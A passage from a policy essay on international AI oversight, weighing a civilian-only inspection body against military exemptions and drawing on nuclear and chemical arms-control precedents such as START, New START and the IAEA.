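Other evidence weakens the case for leaving out military AI. The United States voted against even the UN's scientific panel, which covers only civilian AI. Excluding military AI may be necessary to bring in Washington, but it was not sufficient in that case. Intrusive inspections also don't always keep countries away. Wasil and colleagues count 193 members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has inspectors, and 187 of the Biological Weapons Convention, which does not. Trade restrictions and the declining value of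 chemical weapons probably led countries to accept inspections, and an AI agreement would need a substitute for them.

Critics of a civilian-only body say it would miss the most dangerous work. They have a point, because armed forces have reasons to remove a model's refusals, connect it to weapons and train it to attack. An accident in a military programme could also spread beyond it. A body that had examined only commercial AI might give false reassurance about the safety of AI as a whole.

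This objection is weaker for AI than for early nuclear technology. Zaidi and Dafoe note that states controlled nuclear technology in its first decades, while private companies are developing most AI. A civilian inspectorate in 1946 would have seen almost nothing of the bomb programmes, but one for AI could examine a company's commercial model before the defence ministry received its copy. Inspectors would then know a good deal about the model the ministry started with, though not everything its engineers later added. This advantage would disappear if governments began to develop their own frontier models in secret, or if companies moved their best work where inspectors could not go.

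The founders can reduce the second danger by exempting only a declared number of chips in a particular hall and keeping everything else under oversight, even when the customer is an army. An exemption based on purpose is easy to abuse, because a company and a friendly ministry can describe almost any model as defensive. The nuclear rules also require safeguards to resume when material returns to peaceful use. Similarly, a model trained on the exempt chips should face full evaluation before the company can sell it to a hospital.

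With those rules, a civilian-only body seems worth founding even if it covers only part of the risk. Without a declared ceiling on exempt chips, relabelling chips as exempt would be so easy that strict rules for companies might mainly encourage them to seek defence contracts.

### Separate rules for armed forces

The nuclear powers never asked the IAEA to count their warheads. The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, limited their long-range nuclear weapons through bilateral treaties and inspected each other. Under the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which took effect in 1994, inspectors could visit some sites at short notice and monitor others permanently. Its successor, New START, allowed up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors could count the warheads on a missile while covers hid their design.

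States could divide AI oversight in a similar way. An international body would oversee commercial models, and the United States and China would make a separate agreement about their exempt halls. They could begin by exchanging totals of exempt chips twice a year through the incident channel they have already agreed to set up. Visits to count covered chips could come later. The two governments can offer each other equal access, which makes the arrangement easier to defend at home. Outsiders would still depend on what the two governments chose to tell them.

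Letting the bilateral work come first has a precedent. In 1989, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to exchange data on their chemical stockpiles and visit some of each other's sites, three years before negotiators finished the Chemical Weapons Convention. Each learned something about inspecting the other before most countries had to commit themselves.

Bilateral rules can break down when relations between the two states worsen. Russia stopped inspections under New START in August 2022 and suspended its participation the following February, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both sides said they would keep to the limits on warheads, but neither could send inspectors to verify this, and the treaty's term ended in February 2026. The IAEA's work at civilian sites in both countries continued, and its conclusion for 2024 still covered Russia and the United States. That is a good reason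 to keep the two arrangements separate, even though safeguards at a few civilian sites constrain the nuclear powers very little.

The harder problem is that the United States and China may not have similar numbers of chips, whereas the American and Soviet arsenals were roughly equal when the two governments negotiated START. China has long refused to join American and Russian talks on limiting nuclear weapons because its own arsenal is much smaller. It could reject limits on chips for the same reason. If the United States had more exempt chips, an equal ceiling would constrain it more, while a freeze at present levels would preserve its lead. Moscow thought the Baruch Plan would also preserve an American lead.

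Zaidi and Dafoe point to another difference between nuclear weapons and AI. Once a country can strike back after a nuclear attack, extra warheads add little, so both sides can safely stop building them. Nobody has identified a comparable point beyond which more capable AI would be of little extra use to an army. Exchanging chip totals wouldn't require either side to stop developing AI, so the United States and China could start with that while they argue about limits.
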